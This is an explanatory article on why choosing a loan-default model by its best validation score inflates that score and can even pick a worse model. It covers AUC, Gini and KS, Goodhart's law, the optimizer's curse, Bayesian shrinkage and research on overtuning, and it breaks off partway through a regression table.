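# Optimising a Predictive Model Against a Single Validation Metric: Goodhart's Law and the Case of Loan Default Models

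## What does it mean to optimise a model against one validation number?

Optimising a predictive model against a single validation metric means building many versions of the model, scoring each on the same held-out data, and keeping the version with the best score. This is ordinary practice in machine learning and in consumer lending, where the models estimate how likely a borrower is to default. Once a team uses the score to choose between versions, it becomes a target as well as a measurement. The best score can then overstate how well the chosen model will perform on new data, and a long search for a higher score can end with a worse model than a shorter search would have found. Writers on machine learning often connect this problem with Goodhart's law, an adage from monetary economics about statistics that become targets.

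The running example is an invented lender that makes consumer loans and wants a model to give every applicant a risk score, with higher scores for applicants more likely to default. The lender has set aside 5,000 loans it approved in the past, 250 of which ended in default. Its analysts build candidate models from other past loans and compare them on these 5,000. The candidates all have an AUC (defined below) near 0.75, and the lender keeps the model with the highest AUC.

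### Training, validation and test sets

A flexible enough model can memorise the loans it was trained on, so its accuracy on those loans is poor evidence of how it will do on new ones. Analysts therefore divide their data into three sets. An algorithm fits each candidate model's parameters, such as the weights in a regression, to the *training set*. The analysts then compare the fitted models on the *validation set* and choose among them. They leave the *test set* unused until every choice is final, a restriction that *Train, Validation, and Test Sets*, a textbook chapter, calls "protected status".

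The validation set is needed because fitting doesn't settle every choice about the model. The lender's analysts must still choose the kind of algorithm, which facts about the applicant to include, how to treat missing answers, and settings such as the maximum depth of a decision tree. They try different options and compare the validation scores. No candidate's parameters are fitted to the 5,000 validation loans, but those loans still influence the final model because the analysts use them to choose among the candidates. This influence is slight with two candidates but can be considerable with a thousand, and a team that selects models this way is said to "optimise against" the validation set.

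The word "validation" is used differently in machine learning and in credit. The credit bureau Experian, in *Understanding Validation Samples Within Model Development* (2018), describes a random split, commonly 70/30 or 80/20, in which the modeller builds the model on the larger part and then applies it to a "holdout validation sample" to check its accuracy. Because this sample is used only after the model is built, it is what machine learning practitioners call a test set. Experian distinguishes it from an *out-of-time* sample, which comes from a different period or customer campaign, preferably a more recent one. Bank supervisors use the word more broadly. In the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), validation is a review of whether a model performs as expected, including its design and assumptions, and it generally happens before the model is first used.

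Machine learning researchers also use the term "test set" loosely. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, by the computer scientist Moritz Hardt, describes public research benchmarks in which researchers can do anything with the training set and then rank models on the test set, so they use the "test set" to choose between models. Whether data is a validation set or a test set depends on whether anyone used it to choose a model. The lender's 5,000 loans are a validation set because the analysts use them to choose a model. If the analysts had settled on one model before looking at the loans, the same loans would have been a test set.

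### AUC, Gini and KS

The lender ranks candidate models by a single headline metric, which in credit is usually the Gini coefficient. In *How High Does Your Gini Need to Be?*, Tran and Nguyen (2026), writing from inside a Vietnamese lender, report that the Gini appears in model documentation, vendor comparisons, reports to regulators and the internal sign-off. The Gini is a rescaled AUC, so this section explains AUC first.

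Pick one defaulter and one repayer at random. AUC is the probability that the model gives the defaulter the higher risk score, with a tie counting as half:

AUC = Pr(defaulter's score > repayer's score) + ½ Pr(the scores are equal)

A model that scores at random gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. (The initials stand for "area under the curve", the curve being a plot of the share of defaulters caught against the share of repayers wrongly flagged, as the cut-off moves. The area and the probability are the same number.) The Gini coefficient stretches this so that chance sits at zero:

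Gini = 2 × AUC − 1

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, or KS, looks for the one cut-off at which the model separates the two groups best:

KS = the largest value, over all cut-offs, of (share of defaulters flagged − share of repayers flagged)

Five borrowers are enough to work out all three by hand. Let two defaulters have risk scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three repayers 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. That makes 2 × 3 = 6 pairs. The defaulter at 0.9 outranks all three repayers. The defaulter at 0.4 outranks the repayers at 0.3 and 0.1 but not the one at 0.5. Five pairs of the six are in the right order, so AUC is 5/6, or 0.833, and the Gini is 2 × 5/6 − 1 = 0.667. For KS, try each score as the cut-off:

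| Flag everyone scoring at least | Defaulters flagged | Repayers flagged | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 3 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 3 | 0.167 |
| 0.4 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 3 | 0.667 |
| 0.3 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 3 | 0.333 |
| 0.1 | 2 of 2 | 3 of 3 | 0 |

The KS is the largest difference, 0.667. It matches the Gini here by coincidence. Moving the second defaulter from 0.4 to 0.2 lowers the Gini to 0.333 but the KS only to 0.5.

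AUC, Gini and KS depend only on the order of the scores, so doubling every score changes none of them. According to *Performance Metrics and Model Evaluation*, a textbook chapter on credit scoring, European and Asian retail lenders tend to report Gini, American consumer lenders tend to use KS, and academics prefer AUC.

In the standing example there are 250 × 4,750 = 1,187,500 pairs of a defaulter and a repayer. A candidate with an AUC of 0.75 orders about 890,000 of them correctly and has a Gini of 0.50. The same textbook chapter compares two standard methods on a public file of Taiwanese credit card accounts. On 9,000 held-out accounts, a logistic regression reached an AUC of 0.715, and gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, reached 0.780. That difference of 0.065 is big enough to be a real improvement, but according to the chapter, a difference of 0.005 on a file of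 that size is noise. Late in a long tuning exercise, the candidates may well differ by no more than that.

### Goodhart's law

The British economist Charles Goodhart coined his law in 1975, at a conference of the Reserve Bank of Australia. Central banks could not control inflation directly, so in the early 1970s many of them began to target the growth of some measure of the money supply. They looked for a measure that had kept a steady relationship with national income, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. In the encyclopedia entry *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart recalls noticing that the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen as targets. His law was that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". He adds that he meant this as a throwaway line, based on limited observation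 and no deeper analysis.

The version of Goodhart's law that most people know comes from a later paper on the auditing of British universities, *'Improving ratings'*, by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern (1997): "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Goodhart and Strathern make different claims. Goodhart's concerns a relationship between two quantities, one that an authority can influence and one that it cares about, and he predicts that the relationship will tend to fail when the authority relies on it. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, adds that these relationships are real but depend on the institutions of their time. Spurious patterns are a separate problem. Strathern's sentence does not mention a second quantity or a controlling authority, and it omits the qualifier "tend to". It applies to exam results and league tables as readily as to money,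 and also to validation scores, but it does not specify how the measure fails or how badly.

One detail of the monetary story is close to the lender's situation. Each country, Goodhart writes, tended to pick the monetary measure that had looked most stable up to the date of choosing. Anyone who picks the best of several records on past data should expect some disappointment afterwards, even if nobody reacts to the choice. Goodhart's own explanation runs through behaviour instead: people adjust to a target, and officials who have set one like to be able to show that they met it. He has since taken the law to machine learning himself. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart’s Law and Machine Learning*, give consumer credit scoring as one of the uses that bring prediction models into conflict with it. (Later writers have split the law into several variants, and have argued over which failures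 belong under the name.)

The *proxy* is the quantity someone optimises, and the *goal* is the quantity it stands in for. The lender's proxy is AUC on 5,000 old loans, and its goal is something like profit on future loans, at a tolerable level of losses. Using a proxy is reasonable in itself, since nobody can observe the profit on next year's loans. In *On the strength of goodhart's law*, Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi describe formal work that tries to separate the cases where optimising a proxy serves the goal from those where it does harm.

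### Three gaps between the score and the goal

The lender's score can part from its goal in three places, and they have little to do with one another.

The sample differs from the population it came from. Statisticians treat the 5,000 loans as a random draw from a much larger population of similar loans, and a different draw would have given a different AUC. A standard formula, published by Hanley and McNeil in 1982, gives the size of this wobble. Write A for the AUC, m for the number of defaulters and n for the number of repayers. Then

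variance of AUC = [A(1 − A) + (m − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (mn)

where Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A). With A = 0.75, m = 250 and n = 4,750 the variance is about 0.00033 and the standard error, its square root, about 0.018. A candidate that scores 0.75 could therefore easily have a true AUC, across the whole population, of anything from 0.71 to 0.79. The 250 defaulters account for nearly all of this. Doubling the number of repayers leaves the standard error at 0.018, while doubling the number of defaulters brings it down to 0.013. So a file of 5,000 loans is, for this purpose, a good deal smaller than it sounds. (Comparisons between two similar candidates are usually less noisy than either score taken alone, because both candidates face the same 5,000 borrowers and share much of their luck.) Sampling error of this kind is what makes a long search risky. As Hardt (2015), in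 *The reusable holdout*, puts it with the help of a well-known cartoon, test enough colours of jelly bean for a link with acne and one of them will show it.

The metric also differs from what the lender wants. Even if the lender knew the true AUC of every candidate, it would not know which one earns the most, because AUC counts each pair of borrowers alike, whether the defaulter owed 500 dollars or 50,000. Tran and Nguyen give the example of a Gini of 0.55, which may be ample for a cautious lending plan but too low for an aggressive one.

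Finally, the population at deployment differs from the one in the validation set. The lender's 5,000 borrowers are people it approved, but the model will score everyone who applies. Their records are also old. Hand (2004), in *Good practice in retail credit scorecard assessment*, points out that a lender cannot be sure a borrower is good until the loan term ends, and that every scorecard (the industry's word for such a model) is out of date on the day it goes into use. If the lender's loans run for three years, the newest ones with a complete repayment record are three years old. Applicants may also learn which details improve their scores. In the setting that Hennessy and Goodhart analyse, the training data are clean, but later applicants alter their details to get a better prediction.

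More data of the same kind reduces only sampling error. With a thousand times as many loans in the same proportions, the lender's standard error would drop from 0.018 to about 0.0006. But the validation number would still measure how well each model ranks the wrong people, by a standard slightly different from the lender's own.

### Two meanings of "degrades"

People say that a model or its score "degrades" under heavy optimisation, and they can mean either of two things.

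One problem is that the winning model's score is inflated. Suppose a lender tries 500 candidates and the winner scores an AUC of 0.768 on the validation set, while its true AUC is 0.752. The lender may lose money if it uses the 0.768 to set its loss reserves or approval rate. But if none of the other 499 candidates has a true AUC above 0.752, the lender has still chosen the best model available to it, and only its estimate of the model's AUC is wrong.

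The other is that the chosen model is worse than one the lender had already found. Suppose the best-scoring of the first 20 candidates had a validation score of 0.758 and a true AUC of 0.752. The analysts carried on to 500 candidates and replaced it with one that had a validation score of 0.768 and a true AUC of 0.745. The new model is worse than the earlier candidate despite its higher validation score, though it may still be far better than whatever the lender was using before the search.

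Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, allow for a similar difference when they describe a metric that people have pushed until further optimisation is "ineffective or harmful". A score can be inflated in either case, or while the search is still finding better models, so inflation alone does not show that the tuning did damage. The remedies also differ. A fresh test set would correct the inflated 0.768 in both of the lender's stories, to within sampling error, but in the second story it would not bring back the better model, which the analysts discarded 480 candidates ago.

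## Why does the winning score overstate the winning model?

In the first of the lender's two stories, the highest-scoring of 500 candidates had a validation score of 0.768 and a true AUC of 0.752. This gap can arise without anyone making a mistake. Even if each of the 500 scores is *unbiased*, meaning that its average over many different sets of 5,000 loans would equal the candidate's true AUC, the highest score will still tend to be too high. In auctions, economists call this effect the *winner's curse*. When several firms bid for a contract, the lowest bidder is often one that underestimated the cost, and it may lose money on the job.

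### From two candidates to a thousand

A candidate's score is its true AUC plus an error that depends on which borrowers are in the validation set. Suppose the lender has two candidates, both with a true AUC of 0.75, and each is equally likely to score 0.77 or 0.73. If the errors are independent, there are four equally likely outcomes, and in three of them at least one candidate scores 0.77. The winner's score is 0.77 three times in four and 0.73 otherwise, which averages 0.76. Each candidate's score is right on average, but the winning score overstates the winner's true AUC by an average of 0.01.

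The same thing happens with any number of candidates, and Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Call the candidate with the highest score W, and the candidate with the highest true AUC B. Then

W's score − W's true AUC ≥ W's score − B's true AUC ≥ B's score − B's true AUC

The first step holds because no candidate has a higher true AUC than B, and the second holds because no candidate has a higher score than W. B is the same candidate whichever loans the lender draws, so the last difference averages zero. The first difference, which is the inflation in the winning score, therefore averages zero or more. It averages exactly zero only if B wins on every draw.

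The noisier the scores, the larger the inflation. By the Hanley–McNeil formula, one score on the lender's 5,000 loans has a standard error of about 0.018. Nearly all of that error comes from the formula's third term, which is close to (Q₂ − A²)/m once divided by mn. Because n, the number of repayers, cancels out, adding repayers barely reduces the error.

Now suppose all the candidates have the same true AUC and their errors are independent and normally distributed. The average inflation is then 0.018 times the expected maximum of a set of standard normal draws, one per candidate. This multiplier has no simple formula, but *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* has a table for up to 200 draws and several approximations for larger numbers.

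| Candidates | Expected highest draw, in standard deviations | Average inflation of the best AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.028 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.046 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.059 |

Most of the inflation arrives early. Ten candidates are enough for 0.028, and it takes nearly 600 to double that.

An ordinary confidence interval is also unreliable for the winning score. For a single score, an interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side should contain the true AUC 95% of the time. For the best of 100 independent scores, it contains the true AUC only about 8% of the time, because all 100 errors would have to be below 1.96 standard errors, and 0.975 to the power of 100 is about 0.08. Mudd (2025) and four co-authors describe the same failure on large online experimentation platforms, when a company uses the same experiments to select changes and to measure their effects. They find that the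 bias grows with sampling noise and the selection threshold, and is smaller for changes with large true effects.

### Errors that the candidates share

The figures in the table are too high for the lender because its candidate models' errors are not independent. All the models are scored on the same 5,000 borrowers, so if that sample happens to contain many defaulters who looked safe on paper, every model will score badly.

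Each candidate's error has two parts, one shared by all the candidates and one of its own. The shared part shifts every score by the same amount, so it doesn't affect which candidate wins, and it averages zero over many draws of loans. Only the candidates' own errors inflate the winning score. If the correlation between any two candidates' errors is r, the standard deviation of a candidate's own part is √(1 − r) times that of its whole error. At a correlation of 0.9, this factor is 0.316, so the relevant noise drops from 0.018 to 0.0057. The inflation drops in the same proportion, to about 0.009 for 10 candidates, 0.014 for 100 and 0.019 for 1,000. For 500 candidates it would be 0.017, close to the 0.016 in the lender's story.

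At the assumed correlation of 0.9, the gap between two candidates has a standard error of about 0.008, so a lead of 0.005 is little evidence of a better model. The correlation could well be higher for two versions of one regression that differ by a single variable, and lower for a regression and a large collection of decision trees. The lender can estimate the noise in a comparison from its own data, for instance with the DeLong test, which *Performance Metrics and Model Evaluation* uses to tell a real difference between two AUCs from chance.

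The shared error still has a standard deviation of about 0.017, so the lender remains unsure how good any of its candidates is.

### How much of the winner's lead is real?

So far every candidate has had the same true AUC, so choosing between them could gain nothing. Suppose instead that the true AUCs are spread around an average of 0.750 with a standard deviation of 0.005, again following a normal distribution, and that each candidate's own error has a standard deviation of 0.0057 and is unrelated to its quality. To find the spread of the scores, add the squares and take the root:

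√(0.005² + 0.0057²) = 0.0076

The best of 100 candidates will on average score 2.51 × 0.0076, or 0.019, above the mean candidate. If quality and luck are both normally distributed, they contribute to this lead in proportion to their variances, so the share due to quality is 0.005² / (0.005² + 0.0057²), or 0.43. The winner scores about 0.769, but its true AUC is about 0.758. About 0.008 of its lead is quality and the other 0.011 is luck.

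In general, write q for the standard deviation of the true AUCs, u for the standard deviation of each candidate's own error, and M for the expected highest draw (2.51 for 100 candidates). Then, on average,

winner's lead in score = M √(q² + u²)

real part of the lead = M q² / √(q² + u²)

inflation = M u² / √(q² + u²)

Both the real gain and the inflation grow with M, which grows with the number of candidates. Going from 100 candidates to 1,000 raises the real gain from about 0.008 to about 0.011 and the inflation from 0.011 to 0.014. The longer search therefore finds a better model but overstates its score by more. With 100 candidates, picking at random would gain nothing on average, while a lender who could see the true AUCs would pick a candidate 0.0125 better than average. Choosing by noisy scores instead loses about a third of that possible gain.

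When the noise is normally distributed and equal across candidates, the candidate with the highest score is also the best choice. This can fail if some candidates' scores are noisier than others, and a longer search may then end with a worse model. It can also fail if the errors have heavy tails, meaning that very large errors are more common than under a normal distribution. The calculation also assumes that the candidates were fixed before anyone saw a score. Analysts who use earlier scores to design each new candidate can inflate the winning score much faster.

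The inflation shrinks slowly as the true differences between candidates grow. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler simulated a choice between three options whose true values were a fixed gap apart, with independent estimation errors that had a standard deviation of 1. When the gap was also 1, the best option had the highest estimate 73% of the time, and the winning estimate was too high by 0.54 on average. At a gap of 2, the best option won 92% of the time, and the average inflation was still 0.21. *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives these inflation figures, which replace the 0.22 and 0.05 originally published because of a mistake in the simulation. A lender can therefore be fairly confident that it has found the best of its candidates and still have a poor estimate of how good that candidate is.

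### The optimizer's curse and its correction

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) examines business decisions in which an executive pays for a study that estimates the value of several investments, then picks the one with the highest estimate. On average, the chosen investment is worth less than estimated, even though each estimate is unbiased on its own. Smith and Winkler call this the *optimizer's curse*, and it has the same mathematical structure as the winner's curse in bidding.

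The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *The optimizer's curse* (2026), stresses that the curse makes the estimate too optimistic but does not mean the decision was bad. His own example is a series of choices. Suppose the lender divides its applicants into twenty regions, picks the better of two models in each, and averages the twenty winning scores to forecast how the whole system will perform. Averaging cancels out the random errors, but the forecast is still inflated because each winner was chosen for its high score.

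The remedy that Smith and Winkler propose is Bayesian. It depends on noticing that "unbiased" answers the wrong question for this purpose. An unbiased score is right on average *for a given model*. The lender has a given score, and wants to know the average true AUC of models that get such a score. To work that out, it needs a *prior*, which is a distribution describing how good it expected the candidates to be before it saw their scores. With normal distributions the answer is

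corrected score = average + [q² / (q² + u²)] × (score − average)

Statisticians call this *shrinkage* because it pulls every score towards the average. The fraction in brackets is the 0.43 from before. The lender's winning score of 0.769 was 0.019 above the average of 0.750. Multiplying 0.019 by 0.43 gives 0.008, so the corrected score is 0.750 + 0.008 = 0.758.

*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) explains why choosing the highest corrected score doesn't bring the curse back. Each candidate's corrected score is its expected true AUC given everything the lender has observed, so choosing a candidate based on those observations doesn't change that expectation. When the candidates' scores are equally noisy, shrinkage also leaves their order unchanged, so the lender picks the same model but has a lower estimate of its quality.

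All of this depends on the prior. One reader objects in the comments on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an essay about Smith and Winkler's proposal, that it is not obvious which prior to use. The lender can partly answer this with its 100 scores. Their variance should be about q² + u², so if the lender can estimate u from comparisons between candidates, it can subtract u² to get q². This works best when the candidates are similar. If half of them were hasty early attempts, the average is a poor guide to what a serious candidate should achieve.

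A wrong prior gives a wrong correction. If the lender believes the true AUCs have a spread of 0.010 when it is really 0.005, the fraction rises from 0.43 to 0.75, the corrected score comes out near 0.764, and about 0.006 of the inflation remains. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* argues that mistakes will usually go in this direction, because people who know little about the candidates tend to choose a wide prior, which shrinks the score less. Shrinking towards the candidates' average also doesn't remove the shared error, because the average comes from the same 5,000 loans.

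The lender can avoid the need for a prior by scoring the winner again on loans that had no part in the choice. The errors in this second score are unrelated to the luck that helped the candidate win, so the score is an unbiased estimate of the winner's performance. However, setting these loans aside leaves fewer for choosing between candidates.

### Does the same score count for less after a search?

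Suppose two models each score 0.769 on the lender's 5,000 loans. An analyst specified the first in advance and scored it once. The second scored highest among 100 candidates. The winner's curse seems to show that the score is weaker evidence for the second model. But both models got the same score on the same loans, so it is odd that the 99 candidates the lender discarded should make a difference.

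Philosophers of science have long debated a similar question, called *prediction versus accommodation*. A hypothesis accommodates data if someone designed it to fit them, and predicts data if it fits them without having been designed to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), the Victorian philosopher William Whewell thought that a theory which correctly predicts a surprising result cannot have done so by chance, while John Stuart Mill thought that such successes should impress only the ignorant.

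The position closest to the lender's problem is that of Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*. They suggest that accommodation is a defective method only when it fails to guard against *overfitting*, which means fitting a theory to the noise in the data as well as to the pattern. Their example has two scientists who end up with the same data. Penny proposes her theory after seeing the first part and predicts the rest accurately. Annie sees everything before she proposes hers. Whether Penny's theory deserves more trust depends on what else one knows. If the two theories are identical, the way each scientist arrived at hers makes no difference. If the theories differ but one can inspect both, one can check directly for overfitting, using a score devised by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike:

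Akaike score = log-likelihood of the best-fitting version − number of adjustable parameters

The log-likelihood measures how well the theory fits, and subtracting the number of parameters penalises flexibility. A theory with a log-likelihood of −995 and 20 parameters scores −1,015, and loses to one with −1,000 and 10 parameters, which scores −1,010. Hitchcock and Sober think that once these scores are available, it no longer matters who predicted what. If we cannot see the theories or do not know how the scientists built them, Penny's success is a reason to think that she did not overfit, and we have no such reason for Annie. Hitchcock and Sober take no stand on how often each situation arises in real science, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes.

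Their argument needs a small amendment when the search covers many models. The Akaike score is an unbiased estimate of a model's predictive accuracy, so the best of 100 Akaike scores is too high for the same reason as the best of 100 AUCs. The best one may still belong to the right model, but anyone who wants to know how well that model will predict has to correct for having picked the highest score.

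Other philosophers have held that support for a hypothesis depends only on the data, the hypothesis and prior knowledge. John Maynard Keynes wrote in 1921 that the special virtue of prediction is "altogether imaginary". He argued that people who propose a hypothesis in advance usually have some reason for it, and that this reason makes the hypothesis stronger, so a lucky guess gains nothing from having come first. Colin Howson, writing in 1990, gave the example of an urn with an unknown proportion of black tickets. Someone draws a large number of tickets, replacing each one, and then proposes that the proportion in the urn is close to the proportion drawn. The data support this hypothesis very well, even though it was based on them.

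Against this, the philosopher Deborah Mayo points to a study that compared many infant experiences, such as weaning and toilet training, with later traits such as nail biting. It found several strong correlations, but with so many comparisons, some were likely to appear by chance. The lender's search is more like this study than like Howson's urn, which has only one proportion to estimate and where a large sample is enough to estimate it accurately. The lender had 100 chances to find a model that happened to suit these particular loans.

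Even so, the shrinkage formula supports much of Keynes and Howson's position, because it does not include the number of candidates. A lender that knows the average, the spread of true quality and the noise will correct a score of 0.769 to 0.758 whether it tried 10 candidates or 1,000. The longer search produces high scores more often, but a given score implies the same expected quality in both cases. The formula can also take account of the prior knowledge that Keynes stressed. An analyst with good grounds to expect a model to do well can shrink its score towards a value higher than 0.750.

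The discarded candidates can even strengthen the case for the winner. If only one model has been scored, its 0.769 might be due to an easy set of borrowers, on which any model would have done well. The lender can rule this out if 99 other models averaged 0.750 on the same borrowers and it already had good reason to expect the true average of such models to be 0.750. With the same prior for both, the best estimate of true performance is 0.758 for the winner of the search and only 0.751 for the model scored alone.

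The search matters to anyone who takes the winning score at face value or lacks the information to correct it. This fits weak predictivism, the view that successful prediction is a sign of some other merit in a hypothesis and adds nothing by itself. *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction* (Dellsén, 2025) describes this view as widely accepted and argues that accommodation, which means building a hypothesis around existing data, can be a good sign too. A scientist who has publicly predicted a result has a motive to tamper with the data, while one who accommodates existing data has less to gain from tampering.

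A lender that buys a model from an outside vendor may well lack the information to correct the reported score. If the vendor reports an AUC of 0.769 on loans it had access to throughout development, the lender has to allow for the vendor having tried an unknown number of candidate models of unknown quality. If the lender can get the scores of all those candidates, it can estimate the correction itself.

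## When does further tuning make the chosen model worse?

A longer search can end with a worse model when some candidates have noisier scores than others. Noisier scores are more likely to be very high or very low, and the search keeps only the high ones. The longer the lender searches, the more likely it is to pick a candidate whose noisy score is high by luck over a better candidate with an accurate score.

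### A better family and a noisier one

Suppose the lender's analysts are tuning two families of models. Every version in family A has a true AUC of 0.750, and its score has an error with a standard deviation of 0.004. Every version in family B has a true AUC of 0.745, and its score has an error with a standard deviation of 0.012. All the errors are independent. (Family B might need bank-account records that the lender has for only one loan in nine. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of defaulters, so a ninth of the defaulters triples it.)

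If the analysts try one version of each, A's lead averages 0.005, with a standard deviation of √(0.004² + 0.012²), or 0.0126. A therefore gets the higher score about 65% of the time. Now let them try 50 versions of each. The highest of 50 standard normal draws averages 2.25, so

best A score = 0.750 + 2.25 × 0.004 = 0.759

best B score = 0.745 + 2.25 × 0.012 = 0.772

The worse family now wins more than 99% of the time.

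| Versions tried per family | Average best A score | Average best B score | How often A wins | Average true AUC of the chosen model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.750 | 0.745 | 65% | 0.7483 |
| 10 | 0.756 | 0.763 | 16% | 0.7458 |
| 50 | 0.759 | 0.772 | under 1% | 0.7450 |

The search lowers the chosen model's true AUC by about 0.003, while the winning score rises from about 0.753 to 0.772, so the analysts see only improvement. A short search is enough to cause this, because by the third version of each family the best B score is already higher, on average, than the best A score. The chosen model gets worse because the analysts compare the two families' scores as if they were equally reliable. A lender that knew how noisy each family's scores were would discount B's more heavily and choose A.

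The example assumes independent errors, which makes it harsher than most real searches, where all the candidates are scored on the same borrowers. *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian, 2026) proves how large the inflation can get when errors are independent but unequal in size. It also shows that, for a fixed total number of test items, scoring all candidates on the same items overstates the winner's performance much less than giving each candidate its own items. Some model families can still be noisier than others when they share borrowers. A flexible model's predictions can change a good deal from one version to the next, and then more of each version's error is independent of the other versions' errors.

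### The turning point in a search

Cawley and Talbot (2010) gave an early and influential account of this failure in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*. They use "over-fitting in model selection" to mean improving a selection score past the point where performance on new data begins to decline.

To find that point, they needed to know each model's true error, so they used artificial data. They generated 1,000 data sets of 64 cases each and tuned a classifier on every one by four-fold *cross-validation*. This method divides the data into four parts, trains on three, scores on the fourth, and repeats until each part has been used once for scoring. Tuning optimises the average of the four scores. Averaged over the 1,000 data sets, this validation error kept falling as tuning went on, but the true error fell for about 30 to 40 steps and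 then slowly rose.

Cawley and Talbot attribute the rise in error with further tuning to the variance of the selection score. The lender has only one sample, so the model that scores best in it needs to be close to the best model. A score that is too pessimistic by the same amount for every model still picks the right one. The unbiased score that analysts often want may not, if it varies widely from sample to sample.

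A test on real data, using 13 standard benchmarks, compared two versions of a classifier that judges a new case by its similarity to known ones. The simple version has one setting for how quickly similarity fades with distance, while the flexible version has a separate setting for each feature. The flexible version can copy the simple one by making all these settings equal, so its best possible result is at least as good. In practice, the simple version had a significantly lower test error on most of the benchmarks, and the flexible version was significantly better on only one.

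One of the 13 benchmarks is German Credit, a public file of 1,000 loan applicants with 20 features each. Over 100 random splits with 700 training applicants each, the simple version misclassified an average of 23.5% of the test applicants and the flexible version 25.8%, even though the flexible version had the lower validation error. The benchmark where the flexible version clearly won had the most training cases, 1,300, which fits the idea that the harm comes from noise in small samples. These comparisons show that a larger space of settings can lead to a worse choice. They don't show at which step the search on German Credit became harmful, or whether there was a single such step.

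### Measuring overtuning

Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, supply a measure for individual searches. A *configuration* is one complete set of tuning choices, and the *incumbent* is the configuration with the best validation score so far. Each time a new configuration beats the incumbent's score, it becomes the incumbent. Write E for a configuration's true error on new data. After t configurations,

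overtuning = E(current incumbent) − lowest E of any incumbent up to t

This is zero if the current incumbent is truly the best one the search has had, and positive if the search has replaced a better one. To compare searches on different problems, they divide by the most that tuning had gained:

relative overtuning = overtuning / [E(first configuration) − lowest E of any incumbent up to t]

In the lender's second story, the analysts replaced a model that had a true AUC of 0.752 with one that had 0.745. With 1 − AUC as the error, the overtuning is 0.007. If their first configuration had a true AUC of 0.740, tuning had gained 0.012 at its peak, and the relative overtuning is 0.007/0.012, or 0.58. They lost more than half of that gain, but their final model was still better than their first. If the first configuration had a true AUC of 0.747, the peak gain was only 0.005 and the relative overtuning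 is 1.4. Any value above 1 means the lender would have done better to keep its first configuration.

Schneider and colleagues distinguish overtuning from *meta-overfitting*, the gap between the winner's validation error and its true error. Overtuning requires at least one incumbent to have such a gap, but it does not occur if the gap is the same for every incumbent. They also define *test regret*, which compares the final choice with the best of all configurations tried, including those that never led on validation, so it is at least as large as overtuning.

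A positive value doesn't mean that the search was a mistake. In the earlier example of 100 candidates with equally noisy scores, a new candidate that beats the incumbent by 0.002 is probably better, but it still has about a 43% chance of being worse. Even searches that help on average will therefore sometimes overtune. Schneider and colleagues compare two procedures. One tries a single configuration, with a true error of 0.35, and by definition cannot overtune. The other tries ten and ends with a true error of 0.22, after replacing an incumbent at 0.20. The second procedure overtuned, but it is still preferable because its final error is lower than 0.35.

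### How common and how severe is it?

Schneider and colleagues reanalysed seven public collections of tuning experiments, covering many data sets, algorithms and metrics, to see how often overtuning happens. Each collection recorded a validation score and a separate test score for every configuration, so the researchers could replay each search and estimate how each change of incumbent affected performance on new data. The searches either drew configurations at random or used a fixed grid, which can stand in for a random search.

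The study found no overtuning in about 60% of runs. In about 70%, relative overtuning was below 0.1, meaning the search kept more than 90% of its peak gain. In about 10%, it was above 1, meaning the search ended with a configuration worse than the default or the first one tried.

These percentages exclude about 38.5% of all runs. Schneider and colleagues dropped every run whose best incumbent improved on the starting point by less than 0.001, because the relative measure divides by that improvement and the divisor would be close to zero. The 10% of searches that did harm therefore amounts to about 6% of the full set. The true share is probably higher, because the dropped runs include cases where the starting configuration was the best incumbent and any change to it made things worse.

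Overtuning also varies widely between the collections. FCNet, a set of neural-network experiments, shows almost none. In two others, more than half of the runs overtuned, and more than 15% ended worse than they began. A lender therefore can't assume that the average risk of 10% applies to its own project.

Data on images and text suggest that further tuning can do very little harm. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 30 configurations at a time and compared the one that won on validation data with the one that had the highest test score. The gap between their test scores estimates test regret, and on average overestimates it, because the highest test score is partly luck. On CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small images, the gap averaged between 0.08 and 0.18 percentage points of accuracy, depending on the type of network. On a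 language task with about 4,000 examples, it was between 1.0 and 1.6 points. Overtuning can't exceed test regret, so 30 random tries on the image data caused almost none. A search that learns from its earlier scores, or runs much longer, could cause more.

### What makes it more likely

One of the seven collections comes from an experiment by Nagler and colleagues (2024) that varied several conditions at once, which lets Schneider and colleagues estimate the effect of each. The collection covers four algorithms, three metrics, three sample sizes and four ways of computing the validation score. With ten data sets and ten repeats, it contains 14,400 searches of 500 random configurations each. Every task is a yes-or-no prediction, like predicting whether a borrower will default.

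Schneider and colleagues fitted one regression for whether a search had overtuned and another for how large the relative overtuning was when it had. The table shows their coefficients as multipliers. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. The baseline is an elastic net (a regression with penalties on large coefficients) tuned for accuracy on 500 cases with a single 80/20 split.

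| Change from the baseline | Odds of any overtuning | Size when present |
|---|---|---|
| AUC as the metric | × 2.1 | × 0.8 |
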